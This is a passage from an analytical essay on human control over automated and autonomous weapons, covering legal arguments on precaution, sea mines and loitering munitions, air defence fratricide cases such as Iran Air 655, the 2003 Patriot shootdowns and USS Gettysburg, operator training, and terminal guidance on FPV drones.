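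In clear weather, the same pilot could look at the compound and decide not to strike. The weapon, target list and chain of command would be the same, but one more person would have a real chance to catch a mistake. A label such as "in the loop" does not capture this difference, because the pilot presses the switch on both nights.

### The point of no return

Roorda's legal analysis centres on the moment after which people can no longer influence an attack's direct effects. For a sniper, that is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes well after launch, when there is no longer time to reprogram it. For a machine that searches an area for tanks, it comes when the machine is launched, even if it doesn't fire until much later.

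Whoever lets an attack pass this point must be convinced that its effects will stay within the law and the orders. Roorda names five things that this person needs to know about:

- the situation at the time
- how the weapon works and what it does to a target
- what could change before it strikes
- how accurate the intelligence is
- the legal and operational rules that apply

A person who has doubts about an attack should postpone it, cancel it, or reduce the uncertainty. Roorda's suggestions include a smaller area, a shorter period, an advance warning, a cordon to keep people out, and targets that don't resemble the civilian objects nearby.

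He writes that no rule requires a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians or weigh proportionality by itself, and he therefore rejects the common argument against autonomous weapons that they would have to do both. The law requires a lawful result, which people can achieve through how they use the weapon as well as through what it can do.

This is a persuasive reading of the rules on distinction, but it relies heavily on the forecast. The duty of precaution includes cancelling or suspending an attack when the target turns out to be wrong, and nobody can do that after the point of no return. Roorda cites NATO's standard, which requires only the precautions reasonably feasible at the time. Under that standard, a careful decision can remain lawful even if the attack ends badly. But a commander who could have used a weapon with an abort function gave up a precaution by choosing one without it,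 and should have to justify that choice.

The ICRC calls for tight limits, while Roorda leaves more to the commander. He expects commanders to set limits themselves, and notes the paradox that a prudent commander may restrict a more sophisticated weapon more tightly because it may be harder to predict. An officer can understand a simple mine completely, but not a program with millions of lines of code.

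### Weapons that nobody can call back

The GPS-guided bomb and the basic cruise missile go to an individual target that people chose. The other weapons below search for anything that matches a target profile, so planners can specify the kind of target but not which individual target the weapon will hit.

| Weapon | What people fix beforehand | What they leave to the weapon | Last chance to intervene |
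|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile against a building | Coordinates and route | Course corrections | Launch, or later with a data link |
| Homing torpedo | Course, depth limits, start of the search | Which sound or echo to follow | Launch, or the moment a guidance wire breaks |
| Sea mine | Place, sensor settings, active life | Which ship sets it off, and when | Laying, for most types |
| Harpy | Search area and types of radar signal | Which transmitter to dive onto, and when | Launch |
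| Brimstone, radar-only version | Search area and type of vehicle | Which vehicle in the area to hit | Launch |

A cruise missile navigates by satellite signals or by comparing the ground below with stored maps. If it flies correctly and hits the wrong building, the fault lies with whoever supplied the coordinates. Operators can redirect newer versions of the American Tomahawk by satellite link, so the target isn't final until later in the flight.

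A homing torpedo follows either a vessel's noise or the echo of sound it sends out. The crew fire it towards where they expect the target to be, and usually delay the start of its search so that it does not home in on their own vessel or a friendly one. Depth limits can keep a torpedo meant for submarines away from surface ships. Many modern torpedoes trail a wire through which the crew can steer them. If the wire breaks, the torpedo continues with the settings it has.

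Sea mines leave the longest gap between the last human decision and the explosion. The oldest type explodes on contact. Influence mines react to a ship's magnetic field, its noise or the change in water pressure as it passes. The people who lay them can set them to ignore small vessels, to let several ships pass first so that minesweepers miss them, or to switch off after a certain time. None of these settings distinguishes a troop transport from a cargo ship of the same size and build.

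The Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radar transmitters, has a much narrower target profile, since few civilian objects transmit like an air defence radar. The planners know what type of transmitter it will attack but not what will be nearby, because the enemy decides where to put the transmitter and may have parked it beside a clinic. A good profile can therefore largely deal with distinction but not with proportionality, because nobody can weigh the harm to bystanders without knowing who they are. Some newer loitering munitions send video to an operator, who can check the area before the strike.

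Brimstone is a British missile that aircraft fire at armoured vehicles. The original version recognises them by comparing radar echoes from the ground with a stored pattern. Before launch, the crew can set a search area, so that the missile ignores vehicles on the way there and destroys itself if it finds no suitable target inside. The seeker can distinguish a tank from a car but cannot identify whose tank it is, so the crew need to know that friendly forces are outside the area. For Afghanistan, Britain added a laser seeker so that a person could also mark the exact vehicle to attack.

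### The Jagvivek, 12 December 1988

A US Navy exercise off Hawaii showed how a preset plan can fail when something unexpected appears. An F/A-18 jet from the aircraft carrier Constellation fired a Harpoon, an anti-ship missile with a radar seeker, at an old hull in a missile range. The missile instead hit the Jagvivek, an Indian freighter bound for Singapore, and killed a crewman. More people might have died if the missile had carried an explosive. The Navy said the jet had fired so close to the freighter's path that the seeker homed in on the freighter instead of the hull (Deseret News, *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship, killing 1*, 1988).

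The Navy had tried to keep merchant ships away from the missile by closing several thousand square miles of ocean to them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Kills Merchant Ship's Crewman*. It had issued a notice to mariners four days earlier and broadcast warnings over marine radio.

The freighter's captain, P.M. Mirchandani, disputed that he had strayed into danger. He said the range had given him a course to steer, and that he learned 40 minutes before the impact that he was clear of the area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988). A Navy spokesman replied that an inquiry would look into everything. Another said crews normally search the area for ships and aircraft before firing, and that he would find it hard to believe they had not done so that day.

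The two versions imply different failures. If the captain was right, somebody at the range knew about the freighter and the warning never reached the people who fired, much as the analysts' reports of children never reached the ground force in Uruzgan. If he was wrong, a notice and radio broadcasts were not enough to keep a ship out. Both newspapers were writing within two days of the accident, while the inquiry was still open, and they disagreed on whether the ship was 250 or 550 feet long. The Navy did confirm that the missile followed the wrong ship.

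The missile's speed helps to show when the plan went wrong. The Los Angeles Times gave it as 684 mph and the nominal range as 65 miles, so even the longest flight would have taken

65 ÷ 684 × 60 ≈ 5.7 minutes.

A freighter at 15 knots covers less than two miles in that time, so the Jagvivek must already have been near the missile's path when the pilot fired. The situation changed little during the flight, and the planners had wrongly assumed that the sea around the target was empty. A search just before launch could have revealed the freighter if it covered all the water where the seeker might pick up a ship, not only the area around the hull. The pilot could not have searched by eye because both ships were beyond visual range.

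### How the search area changes the risk

A planner can limit the chance of such a mistake by giving the weapon less space to search. The following calculation is illustrative and its numbers do not describe any real weapon. A munition searches for a type of armoured vehicle in an area that also contains civilian look-alikes, such as tractors and construction machines, at an average of 0.5 per square kilometre. Each has a 2% chance of matching the target profile by mistake, independently of the others. If the area is A square kilometres, the chance of at least one false match is

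P = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^(0.5 × A).

A search area of 100 square kilometres contains 50 look-alikes, so P = 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. An area of 10 square kilometres contains five, so with the same sensor P = 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. The sensor's error rate also matters a great deal, as the same formula shows for three different rates.

| Chance of a false match per look-alike | Search of 10 km² | Search of 100 km² |
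|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 2% | 10% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 92% |

Searching a tenth of the area with a 5% error rate is less likely to produce a false match than searching the whole area with a 1% error rate. A planner who can shrink the search area tenfold may therefore reduce the risk more than an engineer who cuts the sensor's error rate fivefold.

The formula assumes that the look-alikes are spread evenly, that the munition examines each one exactly once, and that it keeps searching after a match. A munition with one warhead would stop at its first match, so its chance of striking a civilian vehicle would also depend on whether it came across a real target first.

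The most doubtful assumption is that the errors are independent. If all 50 look-alikes were tractors of the same model with equally hot engines, the sensor would probably accept all of them or none. In that extreme case, the chance of any false match would fall from 64% to 2%, but a false match would make every tractor in the area count as a target. The average number of false matches is one in both cases. A force that releases many munitions at once should worry more about correlated errors, because all the munitions could fail in the same way.

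Planners can rarely be sure of the inputs. Vehicles gather on roads and in villages, so 10 square kilometres around a market may hold more of them than 100 in open country. Their number also changes with the time of day, the harvest or the flight of refugees. Testers measure false matches on ranges where they know every object. Battlefields have smoke, rain and damage, and the enemy builds decoys or hides tanks among trucks. Even if the 2% is accurate for the test range, it could be wrong by several times in war.

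Time matters for the same reason. If five look-alikes are in the small area at the start and five more arrive every hour, the munition examines 20 in three hours, and the chance of a false match rises from 10% to 33%. Limits on area therefore work properly only with limits on duration, and Roorda includes both among his safeguards.

To keep the search area small, planners need either very recent information about where the target is or a stationary target. A tank moving at 30 km/h could be anywhere in a circle of 10 square kilometres about three and a half minutes after somebody last saw it. After eleven minutes, the circle covers 100 square kilometres. If planners have neither recent information nor a stationary target, they have to accept a larger risk of a false match, accept a greater chance of missing the target, or use a weapon that a person can guide.

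### Limits that the law builds into weapons

States have regulated weapons that cannot be recalled for more than a century, often by specifying what must happen after people lose control of them. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 (U.S. State Department text) bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person laying them "ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. These rules limit how long or where an unattended weapon stays dangerous, without requiring it to recognise anything.

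The convention also forbids states to lay contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's version of the text. This leaves an obvious gap, because a navy can nearly always claim a second purpose. Outsiders can check whether a drifting mine still works after an hour, but they will struggle to prove why a navy laid its mines.

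The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. The treaty also does not cover modern influence mines, because its text refers only to contact mines. Drafters who define a weapon by its trigger risk the same gap when engineers develop a new trigger. The article nonetheless concludes that the treaty has shaped the customary law on sea mines, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

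States have set numerical limits on how long some land mines can remain live. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90% of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. A back-up feature, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

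The Mine Ban Treaty of the following year goes further and bans anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off, however long they last. It does not cover mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, treats this difference as evidence that human control is a principle behind the treaty, and as a precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch coordinates the campaign for such a ban.

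The treaty's text partly supports this reading. With a remote-controlled mine, a person can see who is coming before deciding whether to detonate it. But the treaty doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines, which also explode without anyone deciding to detonate them. If control had been the drafters' only concern, they would have had reason to ban those too. The preamble describes the suffering and casualties that anti-personnel mines cause, so this harm probably mattered to the drafters at least as much as control did.

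For cluster munitions, by contrast, states treated automatic target detection as a reason to permit a weapon. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, many of which fail to go off and later kill civilians. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans these weapons, but its definition leaves out munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms and can detect and engage "a single target object". Each must also have an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates it if this mechanism fails.

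The German SMArt 155 artillery shell releases two submunitions that descend by parachute, scan the ground for armoured vehicles and fire at what they find. The gunners choose the area, and the sensors select which vehicle in it to hit. Two such submunitions leave far less unexploded ordnance than hundreds of small bomblets, which was the danger that the drafters of the Convention on Cluster Munitions wanted to remove. The treaty's exemption for such weapons does not require the "target object" to be military, so the gunners still have to find out what else is in the area before they fire.

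## What does the crew control when an air defence system can fire by itself?

An air defence crew supervise their weapon while it operates, whereas gunners cannot influence a SMArt 155 shell once it leaves the barrel. The crew watch what the radar detects, can usually prevent the weapon from firing, and with some systems can abort a missile already in flight. How well they use these controls depends on how many seconds they have and whether they understand what their screens show.

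### Why armed forces automated air defence

An anti-ship missile that skims the waves stays below the horizon for most of its flight, so a ship's radar cannot detect it until it is close. If the radar is h₁ metres above the sea and the missile h₂ metres, the radar can first detect the missile at a distance in kilometres of roughly

D = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂).

For a radar at 16 metres and a missile at 4 metres, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√16 + √4), or about 25 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound, covers this distance in 83 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second covers it in 28 seconds.

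The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar and computers take 7 seconds to confirm the track and prepare an interceptor. The interceptor averages 900 metres per second and has to meet the missile at least 3 km from the ship. (These numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real system.) The time left for a decision about the faster missile is then

(25 − 3) ÷ 0.9 − 3 ÷ 0.9 − 7 ≈ 14 seconds,

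where the first term is the time the missile takes to come within 3 km and the second is the interceptor's flight. A crew would also like a second shot in case the first one misses. If they need 3 seconds to see that it has missed, the first interceptor has to meet the faster missile almost 9 km out, and they must fire it nearly at once.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
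| From the horizon to impact | 83 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Time to decide, with one shot | 63 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Time to decide, with a second shot in reserve | 55 seconds | 1 second |

An officer with 14 seconds can confirm a decision that somebody else has prepared, but can hardly investigate an unclear contact. If four fast missiles arrive together and one officer handles them in turn, the officer has three and a half seconds for each. A radar aircraft overhead can give the officer more time because its radar reaches beyond the ship's horizon.

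Radar can detect a ballistic missile earlier because the missile falls from a great height, but it is also much faster. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) considers such engagements too complex and too short for people to take part in every step. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, is otherwise sceptical of automatic fire.

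### How Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot divide the work

In manual mode, people direct the main steps of an engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the computer detects, tracks and classifies objects and prepares a shot, but an operator must authorise it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Changing the mode can therefore move an operator at the same console from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Not all three systems offer every mode, and they divide the steps differently.

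| Step | Phalanx | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The gun's own radar | The ship's radar, with data from other ships and aircraft | The battery's radar |
| Classification | Computer checks speed and course | Computer applies rules that the crew set, and the crew add other information | Computer labels the track, and the crew can question the label |
| Engagement with human approval | Operator presses the fire button | Crew order the shot | Operator authorises the shot |
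| Automatic engagement | Gun fires at whatever meets its criteria | System fires at tracks that match the crew's rules | System fires at tracks it classifies as threats |
| Veto | Operator orders the gun to hold fire | Officers order the crew to hold fire or break off | Operator halts the engagement or aborts the missile in flight |

Phalanx is an American gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. It has no equipment of its own for identification friend or foe (IFF), the coded radio exchange by which an aircraft identifies itself as friendly. It can hit targets only within about 1.5 km, which the faster missile above crosses in less than two seconds. So in practice the crew's main decision is when to switch on automatic fire, and they have to make it before they know what will come. In February 1991, a Phalanx in an automatic mode on the American frigate Jarrett fired at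 chaff, metal strips that confuse radar, released by the battleship Missouri. Several rounds hit the Missouri.

Aegis connects a warship's main radar, computers and missiles. The crew can write rules in advance for which objects the system should treat as threats, based on their speed, height, course and distance. These rules form a target profile that the crew can tighten or loosen during a mission. A captain can limit automatic fire to objects that closely resemble an incoming missile and leave other decisions to people.

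Patriot, the US Army's long-range air defence missile, gives its crew less room to adjust. It has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, and Hawley describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. An engineer at one of the main contractors told him that its logic came from Safeguard, a system built in the early 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies at that height, and a false alarm matters less in a nuclear war, but Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and airliners.

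Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, because the software could not cope reliably with unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. The policy changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews had used automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scud missiles. People told stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accident followed, and in Hawley's view the Army came to trust the system too much.

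### Iran Air 655, the Patriot shootings and flight 752

In the four best-known mistakes, what the equipment displayed and what its crew believed did not always match.

| Aircraft | What the machine displayed | What the crew believed | Time available | Mode in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | An Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | The captain authorised the shot |
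| British Tornado, 2003 | The symbol for an anti-radiation missile | The missile was coming for their own radar | About a minute | Accounts differ |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | A ballistic missile was approaching | Hawley gives no figure | Automatic, with launchers on standby |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020 | An aircraft on a false bearing | A hostile target was approaching Tehran | Less than a minute | An operator decided to fire |

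The cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988 when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew radioed warnings, received no answer and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, compared the ship's recorded Aegis data with what the crew had told each other and found that Aegis had worked as designed.

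An operator had reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14s, which his equipment had probably picked up from another aircraft near the airport. Others then called out falling altitudes while the recorded altitude was rising. The captain was occupied with the gunboats and had little time to check. The display design also contributed, because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and a sailor had to compare successive numbers on a small display to find out. Still, the captain of the nearby frigate Sides judged the same aircraft not to be a threat, so the error was not inevitable given the available information.

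A Patriot crew made the opposite kind of mistake on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, by believing a wrong computer classification. The computer had classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The Tornado did not reply to an IFF query, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules on self-defence. It also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because the aircraft was about to change course.

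The British board described a crew who chose to fire, but Hawley attributes both Patriot shootings to the way the Army used automatic mode, and writes of the system "remaining" in that mode afterwards. Whether the crew approved the engagement or failed to stop it, they relied on the same false symbol.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made them ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker, searching for a missile that did not exist, detected the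 F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

The director had a real veto, but he did not know or had forgotten that his order would lift it. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he failed to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18. Hawley's explanation is convincing on the main point, because the commanders' safeguard had turned an ordinary preparatory order into a command to fire.

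On 8 January 2020, Iran's armed forces used a Tor, a Russian-made mobile missile system, to shoot down flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defence crews were expecting retaliation. According to Iran's civil aviation investigators, the Tor's crew had moved the unit without realigning it with north, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the city's airport but appeared to be coming from another direction. The operator tried to report the target, but his message did not reach the command centre. He fired without the required permission and later fired a second missile.

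This account comes from Iran, whose own forces fired. A Canadian government team that examined the case in 2021 found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack, but criticised it for not supporting its explanation with evidence and for leaving its airspace open to airliners. Officials had hours to close the airspace, which would have protected the flight however badly the crew had set up the unit.

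The F/A-18 case was the only one in which the system clearly fired automatically without anyone intending it to. The crews in the other cases also had more time than a fast sea-skimming missile would allow, but several hours less than the strike cell in Kabul.

### USS Gettysburg and the jets over Kuwait

The cruiser Gettysburg nearly repeated the 2003 losses on the night of 21 December 2024, while protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea. It fired two missiles at two of the carrier's F/A-18s within about a minute, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Both aviators in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship's crew had targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

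The cruiser's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Their system had tagged the two jets as "unknown", and they mistook the first one, a tanker on its way to land, for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the information sources the crew was missing. The IFF equipment was failing, and the sailors on watch did not know it. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had broken down several times. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead also had faults.

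*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the blog Station HYPO, describes a further safeguard that prevents the ship's missile system from firing at an aircraft that has returned a valid coded IFF reply. If that is right, the software could also block a launch, but this depended on equipment that was not working properly. A missing reply can mean an enemy aircraft, a broken transponder or a broken receiver, and a crew who think their receiver works will tend to assume the aircraft is an enemy.

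Somebody on one of the voice circuits said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times, citing the investigation, reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The missiles' flight took far less time, so an abort order that late could not have saved the first aircraft, though a quick one could still have protected those behind it.

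U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg, where the crew did not challenge the captain's understanding of the situation firmly enough. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The investigators also held the captain responsible. They found that he had little awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it, but concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy relieved him of command about a month after the incident.

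Neither Air Force Times nor TWZ reports which Aegis mode was in use, and both treat the shots as the captain's decision. The Navy has nevertheless changed Aegis as well as the training. A senior officer told TWZ the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident, and another said the IFF problem had affected ships across the fleet.

Official findings on the 2026 war with Iran are much more limited. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian air attack, according to the Associated Press article *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026). All six crew members survived, and the cause was still under investigation. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, also counts the jets as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três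 F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026).

But unnamed sources in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* attribute the losses to a Kuwaiti fighter jet. If they are right, a pilot may have fired on the lost aircraft, and we could learn little from the incident about crews who supervise automatic missile batteries.

### Undertrained supervisors

After the 2003 shootings, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the Army's study of that question. He concluded that the Army had trusted Patriot naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise automatic operation, a job he regards as different from controlling a weapon by hand.

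Supervisors have less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. Because they seldom operate the system themselves, they notice trouble later and take longer to work out what is happening. They also come to trust the computer more with each week that passes without incident, which encourages automation bias. Operators need to understand how the software classifies what it detects to intervene well, so Hawley thinks automation often requires more training.

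The Army had done the reverse after 1991, putting less experienced people in its crews and shortening their training. The Army's own board criticised the "rote drills" that remained, in which trainees practised set procedures instead of working through doubtful cases. Crew members who had only learned the procedure were likely to fail in the same unusual situations as the software. Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He writes that the official requirement for "positive human control" could amount to little more than "a warm body" at the console.

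After 2003, the Army taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to query its classifications, and it added oversight to engagement decisions. The Air Force also took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This prevented another mistake but nearly took Patriot out of the war, because crews often have no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. Hawley wrote that, as of 2017, the training courses were not much longer and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors kept occurring in tests of new software, especially when a test departed from its script.

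The Army ignored Hawley's advice, so he is not a neutral source. But he wrote down his warnings in 1992, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. The benefit of more training is less clear. Hawley says he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this work, and he warns that simulators cannot easily reproduce the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene.

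### Has the operator's role become minimal?

Some researchers see a general pattern behind such failures. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air defence systems from around the world and describes which functions each one automates. It then examines how people and machines interacted in four systems involved in shootdowns. Three were involved in the Iran Air 655, flight 752 and Patriot cases, and the fourth shot down Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014.

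Bode and Watts conclude that as designers handed more tasks to machines, operators moved from active control to passive supervision and ended up with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". The operator makes few decisions, but each may require spotting a rare error within seconds in a system too complicated to check. Human control can therefore be meaningless during an attack, and it can also lose meaning gradually as each new function takes over more of the operator's work. They make this claim about specific targeting decisions, and they acknowledge that crews use these systems under controlled conditions.

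Their remedy is to require that anyone supervising such a weapon, besides being able to abort, understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the machine's output. The Gettysburg's captain had the authority to stop the attack but didn't know enough about the situation. The Patriot director in 2003 lacked the necessary understanding of the system, at least at the moment he gave his order.

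"Minimal" is a poor description of the Vincennes, however. Her crew talked constantly, sent warnings and made the decision themselves, and their mistake was to trust colleagues over accurate data. A more automatic system might have left the airliner alone or fired sooner, depending on the rules its crew had entered. The catalogue cannot settle this because it records what the systems can do, not how well people supervise them. Bode and Watts also chose their four cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can show how control fails but do not support a judgement about air defence in general. They published the study with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, and support a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Bode has since argued more broadly that military practice of this kind lowers the accepted standard of control.

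The main reply is that these weapons exist because people are too slow, and that they often work. Hawley accepts it for attacks by many ballistic missiles at once, in which an operator who insists on approving each shot could be overwhelmed. He warns against too little trust as well as too much. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. Around the time the Gettysburg fired at its own side, the strike group also shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, as a US official told TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. (American policy exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases from a senior review that other autonomous weapons need.)

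Those interceptions show that the ships' defences worked, but not that automatic fire was necessary, since the public accounts do not specify the mode used. The need for automatic fire depends on the threat. A supersonic missile leaves the crew almost no time, but few friendly objects fly like one, so a narrow target profile can do much to prevent mistaken fire. A slower cruise missile is easier to confuse with a jet, as the Gettysburg's crew did, but a crew has about a minute to check, by the calculation above. Automatic fire is therefore easiest to justify against the fastest targets. Even then, the radar has to be detecting something real, as the false track of 2003 showed.

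### Why the failures do not give a failure rate

Hawley mentions that two of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in 2003 (18%) hit friendly aircraft. This count comes from a few weeks of one war, so it is not a reliable guide to the share elsewhere. Even if the 11 engagements were a random sample of Patriot's use, which they were not, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

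The choice of denominator makes an even larger difference. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 40,000 sorties during the same campaign, so the two losses come to one in 20,000 flights, or 0.005%. The first figure is the share of Patriot launches that hit the wrong target, while the second is the share of friendly flights that a Patriot shot down. Many of those flights never came near a Patriot battery, so the risk to pilots who did was higher than 0.005%.

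Neither figure covers attacks that a system missed or a crew wrongly declined to engage, as on the Stark. Fatal accidents lead to investigations, but there may be no public record when a crew correctly overrules a false alarm, and the near misses of 1991 are known mostly from anecdotes. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how long each system was switched on, in which mode, how many friendly and hostile objects it tracked, and how often its crew intervened. Only the armed forces could supply those records, and even the Gettysburg investigation was released with much of its conclusions blacked out.

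## What is left to the operator of a drone that completes its own attack?

Air defence crews hand work to a computer because they may have only seconds to respond to a missile. Operators of small attack drones usually have more time, but they may lose contact with the drone before it reaches its target. For the attack to continue, onboard software must then take over, and the operators' control is limited to what they decided before the link failed.

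### Why jamming moves work into the drone

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is a small quadcopter with a camera and an explosive charge. Its operator wears goggles that show the camera's picture, so soldiers call it a first-person-view or FPV drone. The picture and the steering commands both travel by radio, and a jammer drowns them out with noise.

Jamming is usually worst near the end of the flight, when the operator most needs to steer. Radio signals weaken with roughly the square of the distance. If the operator's transmitter and a jammer beside the target are equally powerful, the drone receives the jammer's signal more strongly by a factor of about

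(distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)².

When the operator is 10 km from the drone and the jammer is 1 km from it, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger than the operator's. At 100 metres from the jammer, it is 10,000 times stronger. Good radios can resist some jamming by changing frequency, but the drone also flies lower as it attacks, and hills, trees and buildings then block the operator's signal.

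An army can also keep the operator connected instead of relying on software. A second drone can relay the signal from higher up. Both armies also fly drones that unreel a thin optical fibre, which no jammer can affect, so the operator can steer until impact. The spool is heavy, though, and the fibre can snag or break.

Ukraine also has reasons to automate besides jamming. Its forces want to take soldiers out of direct combat because Russia has many more soldiers, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute. Flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice, but soldiers can learn to use one with autonomous features in between 30 minutes and a day. In that time they may not learn when its software goes wrong, which Hawley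 found to be the neglected part of Patriot training.

### Four ways to divide the attack

People and software can share the final part of an attack in four ways.

| Arrangement | What the person knows at the last moment of choice | Can anyone still stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| A person steers to impact | What the camera shows, almost until the explosion | Yes, until about the last second, while the link works |
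| A person picks a target and software follows it | What the target and its surroundings looked like at the handover | Only while the link works |
| Software proposes a target and a person approves it | What the software marked, and anything else the person had time to check | By refusing approval, and afterwards only while the link works |
| Software searches an area and attacks | The area, the period and the kind of target, but not which object the drone will hit | Only if somebody is watching over a working link |

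When a person steers a drone to impact, losing the link usually ruins the attack, because the drone crashes or flies past the target. As a result, the drone rarely completes an attack that nobody is watching.

Terminal guidance lets a drone complete its attack without further steering from the operator. The operator marks an object in the picture, and the software stores what that part of the picture looks like. In each new frame, it searches near the last position for the closest match and steers the drone towards it. The software does not have to recognise the object, so it would follow a tractor just as it would a tank. It can lose the target in smoke or switch to a similar object nearby.

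The software typically flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. At an assumed 100 km/h, that takes 4 to 36 seconds. Somebody walking towards the target could cover about 50 metres in 36 seconds.

An early handover protects the attack better against jamming but gives the operator less to go on. The number of pixels an object fills across the picture is roughly

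n = N × w ÷ (2 × R × tan(θ ÷ 2)),

where N is the width of the picture in pixels, w the width of the object, R its distance and θ the camera's field of view. The following figures assume a picture 1,280 pixels wide and a 30-degree field of view. They don't describe a particular drone.

| Distance at the handover | Vehicle 4 metres long | Person half a metre wide |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 32 pixels | 4 pixels |
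| 1 km | 10 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 2 km | 5 pixels | Less than 1 pixel |

CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers have extended the range of automatic target recognition from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. With the camera assumed here, an operator who picked a vehicle at 1 km could see that something was there but could hardly tell a military truck from a civilian one, or notice people beside it. A zoom lens would help. A reconnaissance drone overhead would also help if its crew had already identified the vehicle and could make sure the operator picked the same one.

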